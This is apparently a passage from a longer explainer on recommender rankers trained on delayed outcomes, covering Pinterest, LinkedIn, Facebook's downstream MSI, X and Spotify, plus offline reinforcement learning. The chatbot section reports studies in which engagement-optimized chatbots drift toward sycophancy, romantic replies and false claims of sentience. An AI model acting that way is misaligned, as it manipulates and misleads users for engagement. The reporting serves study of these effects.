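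The team chose the window by looking at how quickly people lose interest. Clicks on saved pins are most common on the day of the save, drop by about half the next day, and by day nine only 0.3% of saved pins get one. So the label counts clicks up to six days after the save. It also counts scrolling past the pin in the user's collection, but only on the day of the save, because users often do this by accident.

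The ranker's new output predicts the probability that the user will save the pin and go back to it. The score formula gives this prediction 1.27 times the weight of a predicted save. Pinterest tested the change for two months in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on saved pins within a week rose 1.18% per user, total time spent 0.39%, and the measure of active users 0.1%.

This label also affects which topics do well. Saves increased most for topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, where people often return to what they saved. Saves tended to fall for health, finance and quotes. People save many health pins but rarely revisit them, a pattern Jiang and colleagues link to topics that call for real-life action. If someone saves a stretching routine, learns it and never needs to look at it again, that save counts as a failure under this label.

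People who go back to a saved pin sooner are also active on more days over the following month. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may be because active people come back sooner anyway. They also note that very active users save far more pins than everybody else, so the label contains little information about the people Pinterest is most at risk of losing.

### Predicting the time until the next visit

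Engineers can predict how long the user will stay away instead of choosing a window. LinkedIn built an early model of this kind for notifications. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, first presented in 2019) studies notifications that only raise the number on the app's icon, so the user has to open the app to find out what they are about.

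Many of their rows are unfinished, because LinkedIn often sends another notification before the user visits. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how long it takes people to develop heart disease and some patients leave the study still healthy. Their solution is survival analysis, which fits a model by making the following product as large as possible:

(product of f(t) over finished rows) × (product of P(T > u) over unfinished rows)

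T is the time until the visit, f is its probability density, t is the observed time in a finished row, and u is the time at which observation stops in an unfinished row. If someone opened the app five hours after a notification, the model scores well if it gave a high probability to a visit at about five hours. If LinkedIn sent the next notification after three hours without a visit, the row shows only that the wait was longer than three hours, and it counts as neither a visit nor a refusal to visit. The model scores well on that row if it gave a high probability to a wait longer than three hours.

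LinkedIn uses the model to compare two choices:

effect of sending = P( visit within T₀ | send now ) − P( visit within T₀ | don't send )

T₀ is a period such as the next four hours. Say a daily user has a 95% chance of visiting with a notification and 94% without one, while an occasional user has a 30% chance with one and 20% without. A model that only predicted visits after notifications would favor the daily user, even though the notification makes less difference to that user. This matters less in a feed, because a user's high chance of returning anyway raises the scores of all the candidate items about equally and leaves their order unchanged.

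In a one-week test, LinkedIn used the model to choose when to send notifications that could wait, such as birthday reminders. Sessions rose by 1.86% compared with sending them immediately, and by 0.67% compared with a simple rule that sent a notification only when the number on the icon was 0 or 1.

Zou and colleagues also use the time between visits, but as a reward in reinforcement learning. The reward is a constant divided by the time the user stayed away, so a return after 12 hours gives twice the reward of a return after 24. Their algorithm passes this reward back to earlier recommendations, whereas the LinkedIn model predicts only the next visit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes how LinkedIn's researchers later tried reinforcement learning as well.

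### One visit, many recommendations

A user may see hundreds of pins and several notifications before a single visit, and the log doesn't show which of them brought the person back. Two common shortcuts are to credit the latest notification or to credit every notification within a certain period before the visit. Yuan and colleagues think both are hard to justify and likely to bias what the model learns.

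Yuan and colleagues have some evidence on the second shortcut. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a visit would follow a notification within a given time, so one visit could count for several notifications. For visits within 4 hours, its AUC was 0.58, against 0.74 for the survival model. At 24 hours, the AUCs were 0.73 and 0.85. Beyond that, the logistic regression got worse, while the survival model reached 0.89 at 48 hours. Yuan and colleagues suggest that longer windows credit each visit to more notifications, making it less and less clear which one led to the visit.

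Survival analysis assumes that, given the user's features, the timing of the next notification is independent of when the person would have visited. LinkedIn chose that timing, so the estimates would be biased if it tended to notify people who were about to open the app anyway.

If someone opens five pins and then saves a sixth, Pinterest's deeper-session label gives all five credit for the save. This does no harm if the five are a random mix, because a dull pin will also appear in many sessions without saves, so its average credit will be low. But the credit is misleading when the mix isn't random. For example, pins that appear early in a session have more of the session left after them, so they collect more credit even if they had no influence on what followed. A ranker can correct for this only if it has some measure of how far the session has gone.

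The rule in *Save, Revisit, Retain* avoids most of this by crediting only the pin that the user went back to. But the user may have opened the app because of a notification or out of boredom and then looked at the saved pin, so the credited pin may have had little to do with causing the visit.

The case for the deeper-session label has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues describe a chain in which deeper actions lead to longer sessions, longer sessions to faster revisits, and faster revisits to retention. After a user opens and saves a pin from the home feed, the session continues for 7.80 more feed views on average, compared with 4.45 for someone who is simply on the home feed. The median user returns about 2.2 hours sooner after a session of more than five minutes than after a shorter one, and about 2.7 hours sooner if the cutoff is twenty minutes.

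Chance can't explain differences this consistent, but Wang and colleagues say the evidence is observational rather than causal. Someone redoing their kitchen will save a lot of pins, stay for half an hour and come back the same evening, all because of the renovation. A ranker that stretched the session to forty minutes might not bring them back any sooner. The live tests are better evidence because Pinterest assigned users at random, and in those tests slightly more people were active each week. So the label as a whole seems to work a little, though possibly for some reason other than longer sessions.

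### Choosing among chatbot replies

A ranker can also choose what a chatbot says. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues tested this on Chai, an app in which people talk to artificial friends and fictional characters. The chatbot writes four replies to each message, a small model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The team trained versions of the scoring model on logged conversations, using different labels. One label counted a reply as good if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, and another if the user didn't ask for a different reply. Across the team's tests, conversations grew by up to 70%. In a separate 30-day test, the model trained on the first label lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. The model trained on the second lengthened them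 by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%, and one trained on a label that required both conditions raised retention by 30.3%. The replies that keep people talking are evidently not always the ones that bring them back. The team left the use of reinforcement learning to later work.

A continuation label may also correlate with things that nobody would choose to reward. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined long exchanges between people and chatbots. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot falsely claimed to be sentient. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to bring up romance. But a scoring model trained on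 continuation would learn the same correlations and tend to give such replies higher scores.

Other developers have since trained the chatbot itself instead of choosing among its replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions, using a model that predicts how likely a reply is to get one. Users reacted with "Love" more often, especially in role-playing and companionship. The most heavily optimized version also started ending conversations unnecessarily.

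Zhu, Cahn and colleagues returned to predicting later behavior in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They work mainly at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. Their model reads the conversation so far and makes 39 predictions about the user, such as whether they will express an insight in their next few messages or come back within a certain number of days.

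In tests with simulated users, the team first chose replies using only predictions of whether the user would return. These predictions differed little from one reply to another, and using them raised the simulated retention rate by 0.78 percentage points, compared with 1.54 for a weighted mix of 26 predictions. A single reply has so little influence on whether someone returns that more immediate signals are more useful to the model. When the team rewarded only the user's agreement with the chatbot, simulated retention rose almost as much as with the full mix, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Zhu and colleagues regard this as sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear.

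Slingshot AI then trained its chatbot, Ash, to prefer the replies that the mix scored highly, and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 real users per group. The share of users who came back the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who came back after a week rose by 2.60. Slingshot AI can't easily measure depression at this scale, because too few people fill in the questionnaires. It instead cites a finding that people who use Ash more also improve more, which is an association, like the one Pinterest found between long sessions and quick revisits.

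## Rankers that predict how other people will respond

The labels discussed so far record what one user does after a recommendation. On a social network, a recommendation can also affect people who never received it. For example, someone shares a recommended post, and their friends comment on it or share it again. A platform can count these reactions and train a ranker to predict them, as it would with clicks.

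Meta has published an undated list of the predictions behind Facebook's main feed. One is how many more comments or replies a post will get if the viewer comments on it or shares it. Others estimate how many extra shares and likes it will get if the viewer shares it. Since the viewer has to act first, the natural way to use such a prediction is to multiply it by the chance that they will:

expected reactions from others = P( viewer shares ) × E[ reactions from others | viewer shares ]

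Meta's list doesn't include the exact calculation, but a term like this might multiply the chance that a viewer shares a post by the number of comments the share would bring. Suppose a viewer has a 4% chance of sharing a friend's holiday photo, which would then get 2 more comments, and a 1% chance of sharing an attack on a politician, which would get 20. The photo scores 0.08 and the attack 0.20, although the viewer is four times as likely to share the photo. A post can therefore rank high in one person's feed mainly because of the comments it would get from other people if shared.

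### Meaningful social interactions

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company settled that December on a new measure for its News Feed, "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018. He cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

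Much of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to Congress. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used these documents to show that staff also had a business motive, because they feared that people who interacted less might eventually leave.

MSI gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment. CBS News instead reports 15 points for an ordinary comment and 30 for one with a photo, video or link, so the two reports may describe different versions. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

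These points measured how well the feed was doing overall. To rank individual posts, Facebook needed predictions, one of which was called "downstream MSI". Hagey and Horwitz explain that a post was more likely to appear in someone's feed if the algorithm calculated that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. Facebook's internal post *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* calls downstream MSI a "model" and proposes to "remove the value of this model in ranking". This suggests that the prediction had its own term in the score formula.

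The MSI overhaul partly worked by Facebook's own measures. In August 2018 tests, people spent less time on the platform, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. But many users told Facebook in surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse.

### What Facebook's staff found

Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". CBS News reports that in November 2019 a researcher also found that shares and "angry" and "haha" reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. These findings suggest that a ranker that predicts resharing will promote such posts, but they cover reshares and reactions in general and don't measure how much the downstream prediction contributed.

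Facebook's tests provide better evidence. When staff reduced the role of downstream MSI for posts about politics ("civic" posts) and health, false content spread less, and Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020. It is unclear exactly what Facebook changed. Hagey and Horwitz write of "reducing" this part of the algorithm, but *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) lists the announcement as "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health".

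The undated *Big Levers* post describes a plan by a team working on societal violence to test removing the downstream prediction for all posts in most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk. In many of those countries, the existing exemption left gaps because the software that identified civic posts missed a lot of them. The team would compare this change for a month with two others. One slowed down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares, and the other demoted posts that had already gone through at least two reshares.

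According to the post, the two limits on reshares had "proven effects" on both misinformation and inflammatory content, but removing the prediction had proven effects only on misinformation. A colleague asked for evidence from at-risk countries, since the data linked in the post came from the US. The reply was that demoting deep reshares had reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, which again is evidence about limiting reshares. So Facebook had reason to think the downstream prediction spread misinformation, but this post doesn't establish that the prediction also spread inflammatory content. The post announces the experiment and contains no results.

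The *Journal*'s headline says that Facebook "Got Angrier Instead" after the 2018 overhaul. Staff warned of this, and publishers and political parties complained of it, but the article quotes no comparison of anger on Facebook with and without the new ranking.

### What Zuckerberg decided

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented several proposals to Zuckerberg and described the meeting to colleagues in an April 2020 memo. One proposal was to extend the change to downstream MSI beyond civic and health posts, and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making changes. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote. He was open to testing it, but Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

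Hagey and Horwitz conclude that he resisted because he worried about engagement. The memo supports this, though it is Stepanov's account of what he said. His condition also made the proposal hard to pass, because the proposal was to remove a prediction of MSI from the ranking, and Facebook would judge that change by its effect on MSI. If the prediction was any good, removing it would lower MSI no matter how much misinformation disappeared.

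In August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone is to comment on or share political content. Hagey and Horwitz call this a similar fix, although Facebook's wording could refer only to the viewer's own reactions.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone rejected the broader accusation, saying that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people exploit any optimization in some way and that the company has a team to limit the damage. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (2021) includes a statement defending the goal of favoring posts that inspire interaction. Stone's point about history is fair, but it doesn't rebut the narrower finding that false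 content spread less when Facebook reduced the role of one prediction.

It's unclear whether Facebook still uses predictions of this kind. Meta's undated list includes extra comments and replies among the predictions it uses most. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists only predictions about the viewer's own behavior, but it covers just "some of the significant predictions".

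### X and replies from the author

Twitter's ranker once predicted whether a post's author would respond to the user's reply. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, reproduced by Social Media Today, the largest was 75, for the probability that the user would reply and the author would then engage with that reply. A reply counted for 13.5, a retweet for 1 and a like for 0.5.

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics described a reply that the author responds to as worth 75 retweets. The effect on the score also depends on how likely the reply and response are, so the formula strongly favored authors who often respond. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of replying to a friend, who responds to half of all replies. The chance of both is 1%, which adds 0.75 to the score, compared with 0.27 for the reply by itself. If the user is just as likely to reply to a celebrity who responds to one reply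 in a thousand, the celebrity's possible response adds only 0.0015.

X appears to have dropped the prediction of the author's response from its current ranker. The company released a new codebase in January 2026, at first without the weights, citing "security reasons" according to Dataconomy. The description X published with its May 2026 update lists 15 predicted actions, from liking a post to reporting it, all of which the viewer might take. A later update made the weights public again. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of that code, counts about sixty predictions and gives a reply a weight of 5, but mentions no term for the author's response. The older codebase has a setting for that term, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, but the value shown there is a placeholder.

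The later update encourages conversation more simply. If the viewer and the author follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. People who follow each other are probably more likely to answer, so the higher weight may have some of the same effect, and the model no longer has to estimate what the author will do.

### Credit that passes through other people

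When someone shares a post on Facebook, the ranker determines how high it appears in their friends' feeds. Friends who see it near the top may comment and share it again, but most will never see it if it is placed at the bottom. The downstream label therefore records a delayed consequence whose size depends partly on the ranker's own later rankings.

This consequence comes through the friends' states rather than the viewer's. The share puts the post in a friend's feed with a comment from someone they know, which gives the friend a reason to argue about it that they didn't have before. A state made up of one user and their history leaves out the friends, so the state would have to include the whole network to describe downstream MSI in reinforcement learning terms. The label then covers the part of the cumulative reward from showing the post to the first viewer that comes from reactions further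 down the chain.

Engineers can train an ordinary supervised model to predict the total, so this doesn't require a reinforcement learning algorithm. Downstream MSI covers more than the immediate response, but it could count as reinforcement learning only if the term means a type of problem rather than a type of algorithm.

This credit is also rough. If four people share a post in a chain and the label covers the whole chain, a comment at the end counts towards all four of their rows. Some commenters might have seen the post anyway through another friend. The label covers only reactions, so it doesn't record whether an argument in the comments made any of them less likely to open Facebook the next day.

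Twitter's label depended on a much shorter chain of events, in which the viewer replied to a tweet and its author responded. It still depended on someone other than the viewer, because the author had to notice the reply and think it worth answering.

### Publishers adapt to the score

In fall 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about animals and self-care struggled to get attention. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

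Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". The parties are somewhat more believable than BuzzFeed, which had lost traffic and had an interest in blaming Facebook, because the parties were admitting to something unflattering. But it also suited them to blame the algorithm.

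A ranker trained on the log takes each post as given. It can learn that attacks get more comments than policy proposals, but no row records what a party would have written if the feed had favored something else. The parties found out what did well by posting and checking the numbers, and then posted more of it. This gave Facebook's ranker more attacks to choose from, even if its predictions stayed the same.

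Meta's list includes one prediction about publishers. It estimates how likely a viewer's interaction with a post from a Page, such as a publisher's or political party's account, is to encourage the Page's administrator to share more content that the viewer will value. This covers the administrator's response to one viewer, but not a decision to write angrier posts because the formula gives them higher scores.

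Publishers were also responding to everything MSI rewarded, including immediate comments and reshares. Most of them probably couldn't tell which part of their reach came from the downstream prediction. If Facebook had removed that prediction everywhere and kept the rest of MSI, much of their incentive would have remained.

It's hard to tell from trends over time how much difference the ranking made. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in fall 2017. That period includes both the launch of MSI and a bitter national conflict. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) notes that similar difficulties arise because platforms often introduce changes gradually and during major events, and because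 users and algorithms influence each other.

### What the Facebook case shows about reinforcement learning

Facebook's experience is good evidence that a feed can affect far more than the person looking at it, even without a reinforcement learning algorithm. A supervised prediction of other people's reactions was enough to spread misinformation, and publishers changed what they posted in response to a scoring formula. Knowing that a platform uses only supervised rankers therefore does little to rule out such effects.

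The documents offer much less support for Russell's claim that feed algorithms learn to change people's preferences to make them more predictable. They fit the simpler explanation that feeds promote divisive posts because people react to them. The parties changed their posts because the people running their accounts could see what was working. Neither effect requires the ranker to have learned that it could gain by changing people.

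We also can't tell from this case whether reinforcement learning would have done more harm. A system trained to maximize MSI over many months might have found even better ways to start arguments. It might also have learned that arguments eventually drive people away, which a label that stops at the end of a reshare chain can't capture. Hagey and Horwitz don't report any test comparing the two approaches.

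## When predicting a later outcome amounts to assigning credit

Pinterest's ranker predicts sums that have the same form as cumulative rewards. Sorting items by such predictions can have the same effect as a step of reinforcement learning, even though the ranker has no model of how users change. Whether sorting has this effect depends on how the platform chose the logged items and what it recommends next.

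### From a prediction to an action value

Suppose a platform labels each logged recommendation with G, the sum of the rewards that followed it. It then fits a model f by making this average as small as possible:

average over the log of ( G − f(s, a) )²

Squared error is smallest when the model predicts the mean. If half the users in some state clicked four times after seeing an item and the other half never clicked, the model minimizes its error by predicting two clicks. With enough data and a flexible enough model, f(s, a) therefore approaches the average total among logged users who were in state s and got item a.

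The incumbent policy chose everything those users saw after item a, so their average outcome reflects item a followed by the incumbent's recommendations. The action value of item a under the incumbent policy is the expected outcome of that same sequence. The two are equal if item a was assigned at random among users in the same state.

Maystre and colleagues, who built Spotify's podcast recommender on this argument, define the action value for a single slot in the app:

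Q(s, a) = E[ sum of all later rewards | state s, item a in this slot, incumbent policy otherwise ]

"Otherwise" covers both the rest of the app on the same day and every later day, because the new ranker controls only one slot and other teams run search and playlists.

Although Q measures the effect of a single departure from the incumbent, a policy that always fills the slot with the highest-Q item does at least as well as the incumbent from every starting state. This is a standard result in dynamic programming. Suppose the platform uses the new rule once and then goes back to the incumbent. The expected total can't fall, because the highest Q is at least as large as the average Q over the items the incumbent might have shown. If the platform also uses the new rule for the next recommendation, the same comparison applies in whatever state the user has reached, so the expected total again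 stays the same or rises. Extending this one recommendation at a time leads to a platform that always uses the new rule.

Here are two invented items, with the average number of clicks per user who saw them:

| Item | Clicks today | Clicks in the next week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| Y | 0.20 | 1.4 | 1.60 |

A click-trained ranker picks X, and a ranker trained on the total picks Y. The second ranker doesn't represent what Y does to people, so it would predict 1.60 whether Y taught them something or got them hooked. If that number is an action value, choosing Y instead of X gains 0.30 clicks per recommendation.

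The click-trained ranker also estimates an action value, but with a discount factor of 0. On this view, the two rankers do the same thing with labels that cover different lengths of time.

Most platforms sort by a score formula that combines several predictions. If the formula is a weighted sum of predicted outcomes, it still ranks by an action value, because a weighted sum of expected values is the expected value of the weighted sum. For example, a formula that adds the predicted clicks today to twice the predicted clicks next week predicts a reward that counts next week's clicks double. The engineers define this reward by choosing the weights. This doesn't hold for terms that don't predict a sum of outcomes, such as the fixed boost that Meta's researchers gave to any video above a threshold.

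The model can be very crude. In an appendix, Maystre and colleagues describe a procedure that sorts users into segments, averages the logged cumulative rewards for each item within each segment, and then shows each segment the item with the highest average. They prove that moving towards this policy is the direction of steepest improvement among policies that treat everyone in a segment alike. The proof uses a version of the policy gradient theorem, the basis of REINFORCE and many other reinforcement learning algorithms. With coarse segments, though, the result covers only small moves towards the new policy, because a large move can change which users end up in which segment, and the old averages were computed on a different mix of users.

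### Spotify's podcast recommender

Maystre and colleagues didn't try to predict a user's total listening, because a single recommendation has too small an effect on it to measure. They instead assumed that recommendations matter in the long run mainly by starting habits with particular shows. They call a show's hold on a user its "stickiness", meaning the number of days on which the user is likely to come back to it after trying it once. For shows the user has never tried, the score is

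score = P( user listens if recommended ) × ( 1 + stickiness )

The 1 is for the day of the first listen. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a comedy show and, after trying it, would come back to it on 2 other days. The same user has a 6% chance of trying a history show and would come back to it on 9 other days. The comedy show scores 0.10 × (1 + 2) = 0.30 and the history show scores 0.06 × (1 + 9) = 0.60. A ranker that predicted only the first listen would choose the comedy show.

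Both parts of the score are ordinary supervised predictions. Spotify already had a model for the probability of listening. To estimate stickiness, the team took people who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier and counted the days they listened to it again in the 59 days after discovery. It then fitted a least-squares regression for each show to predict this count from a list of numbers representing each person's tastes.

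The system counts 60 days in full and ignores any after that, whereas the theory discounts later days gradually. The guarantee then holds only approximately, because the ranker scores a choice on day 30 partly on days too late to count for a choice on day 1. The theory also assumes that people leave Spotify at a fixed rate whatever it recommends, so a recommendation can't get credit for keeping somebody on the service.

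In the first live test, users in twelve markets got a single recommendation in a banner on the home screen, and the team tracked their listening for 60 days. Editors had picked the eligible shows, between 3 and 74 per market. For about 37% of users, all the rankers in the test chose the same show. Among the rest, the long-term ranker raised time spent on the recommended show by 81% compared with ranking by the probability of a first listen. The median also rose by more than 80%, so a few devoted fans don't explain the result. The number of days on which users listened to the show rose by 32%, although fewer people tried it.

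The 81% covers only the recommended show, and a user who takes up one podcast may drop another. A second test, which ran for nine weeks, also measured total listening. Spotify used the long-term ranker to order one row of podcast recommendations near the top of the home screen, drawn from tens of thousands of eligible shows. In the eighth week, users with the ranker listened to 1.7% more podcast minutes across the whole app than users without it. The number who had found a show that they listened to on at least three days, for at least two hours in total, was 5.4% higher. The gains took weeks to build, so a short test would have missed much of the effect.

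Predicting listeners' habits with one show also requires far less data than measuring all their podcast listening. The team used results from the banner test to estimate the value of each ranker's recommendations. When they averaged all podcast minutes over 60 days, they couldn't tell the two rankers apart even with 2.56 million samples. The standard error of this average was more than 350 times that of Spotify's method. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the average would need over 120,000 times as much data to be as precise.

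This saving depends on the assumption that recommending a show affects later listening only to that show, which the team considers unrealistic. A successful recommendation may displace other listening or lead to more of it, and a poor one may annoy the user enough to close the app. If such effects are large, the narrow method precisely estimates a recommendation's effect on listening to that show, but not its effect on total listening. The 1.7% gain in total listening suggests that displacement didn't cancel out the benefit.

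For shows the user already knows, the formula also has to subtract what would have happened anyway. Someone who has listened to a show every day this week will probably listen tomorrow without a reminder. In the team's analysis of past data on three shows, recommendations often appeared to make the most difference to people who had been listening less. Spotify had not yet tested this version of the formula in a live experiment. The subtraction hardly matters for new shows. People in a comparison group, for whom the team chose a show but did not display it, were about one-tenth as likely to discover that show as people who saw the recommendation.

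### Differences in who saw the item

Item Y's advantage in the next week could come entirely from the people who saw it. Suppose that heavy users click 2.0 times a week and light users 0.5 times, whatever the platform shows them. If 60% of the people who got Y were heavy users, compared with a third of those who got X, the averages are:

- Y: 0.60 × 2.0 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 1.4
- X: 0.33 × 2.0 + 0.67 × 0.5 = 1.0

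The figures are the same as before, but now neither item affects the following week. Something that influenced which item people got also influenced the outcome, which is called confounding. The ranker trained on the total would still choose Y and lose 0.10 clicks each time, because X gets more clicks today and is otherwise just as good. The ranker trained on clicks would correctly choose X.

Including the type of user in the state fixes this. If today's clicks are the same for both types, X totals 2.30 and Y 2.20 among heavy users, and X totals 0.80 and Y 0.70 among light users, so X wins in both groups. Rankers usually have a good record of how active each user is, and a model with that record can learn that heavy users come back regardless of what they are shown. The same error can still occur if the new model lacks something that affected the incumbent's choice. For example, another team's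 system might have selected candidates using purchase data that the ranker doesn't have.

Randomization works even when the engineers don't know what information is missing. If the platform chooses between X and Y at random on some requests, both items reach the same mix of heavy and light users apart from chance, and any remaining difference in the following week comes from the items. However, some users get a worse recommendation. There are also few randomized rows, which is a serious drawback when the outcome is as noisy as two months of listening.

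In their theory, Maystre and colleagues assume that the incumbent's choices are partly random, so every item has at least a small chance of appearing in every state. Differences between the averages for users in the same state then measure the items' effects. Without that chance, the incumbent might never show Y to light users. The log would then contain no data on how they respond to it, and the model could only guess from other users.

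Spotify's stickiness data were not random. They included people who had found a show through search and were presumably more interested in it than people who tapped a banner, so the model might have overestimated how long banner users would keep listening. In the first live test, though, the model's predictions matched what users did almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that the model was accurate for the shows editors had picked for the banner, but weaker evidence for the tens of thousands of others in the catalogue.

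### Recommendations that need a follow-up

Even a perfect estimate of the action value can pass over the best plan. Suppose item W gets 0.10 clicks today. It leads to 2.0 clicks over the next week if the platform recommends a follow-up, and to 1.0 if it doesn't. The incumbent recommends the follow-up 10% of the time, so the log gives W a total of

0.10 + 0.10 × 2.0 + 0.90 × 1.0 = 1.20

This is less than the 1.30 for X or the original 1.60 for Y, so the ranker does not choose W. But showing W and then always recommending the follow-up would be worth 2.10. The guarantee is only that the new policy will be better than the incumbent, not that it will be the best possible, so it still holds when the ranker chooses Y, which improves on what the incumbent did.

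After W, the follow-up has the highest action value, so the new ranker might reliably recommend it to a user who reached that point. W would then be worth 2.10 under the new policy. The ranker's estimate for W doesn't reflect this, because it comes from a log in which the incumbent rarely recommended the follow-up. The estimate for W would exceed the one for Y only if the incumbent recommended the follow-up more than half the time. A later round of training could find the plan if the log by then contained enough follow-ups.

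The same dependence can make the ranker overvalue W. If the incumbent had followed up 90% of the time, W would have totaled 2.00 and the ranker would have chosen it. If the team responsible for follow-ups then dropped them, W would be worth 1.10, less than X, but the ranker would keep choosing W until engineers retrained it on newer data.

Spotify's system has the same limitation, since a podcast habit depends partly on whether the rest of the app keeps showing the podcast to the listener. Maystre and colleagues describe their method as coordinate ascent, which means improving one part of a system while the others stay fixed. This suits a company where separate teams run the home screen, search and playlists, because each team can improve its own part without waiting for the others. But changes that help only when two teams make them together may never look worthwhile to either team.

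### One improvement step or several

Reinforcement learning researchers face a similar choice when they learn from a fixed log. They can estimate the action values of the policy that produced the log and improve that policy once, or they can repeat both steps on each improved policy, using the same log. The second approach can find the plan with W because the log includes outcomes for the tenth of W users who got the follow-up.

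In practice, stopping after one step often works better. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared the approaches on D4RL, a set of benchmark tasks in which an algorithm has to learn to control simulated robots from recorded data. The one-step method usually beat the best published results for methods that kept iterating. To rule out differences in implementation, the team also ran its own versions of all the approaches, with these scores (higher is better):

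| Robot and source of the data | One step | Several full steps | Continual small updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, moderately good policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, moderately good policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, moderately good policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Half-cheetah, random actions | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why iterating goes wrong. As the new policy moves away from the old one, the log contains fewer examples of what the new policy would do, so the estimates get worse. Errors also build on each other. For example, if the platform has shown a video to five people and all of them happened to come back often, the video's estimated value will be too high. After one improvement step, the policy will recommend that video too much. A second step using the same five people's data will also give too much credit to other videos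 that lead users to it.

Iterating did better than the one-step method when the data came from random actions. Random data covers many different actions, which keeps the errors small, and the random policy is so poor that its action values are a weak guide. When the team mixed random data with data from a better policy for the half-cheetah, a surprisingly small amount from the better policy was enough for the one-step method to do better.

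A recommender's log looks more like the data on which one step did well, because the incumbent ranker is usually decent and has never shown any given user most of the items. If the comparison holds, a supervised ranker that takes only one step may fall less short of full reinforcement learning than the example with W suggests. But Maystre and colleagues point out that actions in robot simulators have large effects that are easy to detect, unlike most recommendations, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues have no theory of which settings favor one step.

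Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, ask the narrower question of whether an algorithm should move to a new policy in one step or in several smaller ones, each starting from the last. They prove that two steps can reach policies that no single step of this kind can, even if the value estimates stay the same. On nine D4RL tasks, four steps scored slightly higher on average than one when the overall move was cautious (69.1 compared with 66.6) and much higher when it was bolder (79.9 compared with 41.9). Starting each step from the previous policy may not explain the improvement, because a version that tied all the later steps to the first policy scored 0.73 points higher on average.

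Inflated estimates for actions unlike those in the data are less of a problem for rankers than for robots. A robot's joints can move by any amount, so an algorithm can't score every possible movement. It has to search for good ones, and the search can easily stray too far from the data. A ranker can score every candidate on a list and pick the best. It can still pick an item with an inflated estimate, but the system that selects the candidates limits how unusual the items can be.

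Other work suggests that a single step can sometimes earn close to the best possible reward. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) tests a simple method in benchmark environments, mainly video games, in which chance affects what happens. The method estimates action values for a policy that acts completely at random, then always takes the action with the highest value. In more than half of the environments, this earned at least 95% of the best possible reward. In many of the others, the method first needed one to four updates to the values, each of which assumes the best next action instead of a random one. In the example with W, one such update is enough, because it assumes that the platform will recommend the follow-up and so raises W's value from 1.20 to 2.10.

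*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), which introduced this idea, proves that an agent needs to look ahead only a little when every good action earns an immediate reward and bad ones earn nothing. Recommendations often don't work like that. For example, people readily try some podcasts and then abandon them. How many steps ahead a recommender needs to look is therefore an empirical question about its users, which success in video games doesn't answer.

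### Fitting a model to observed totals

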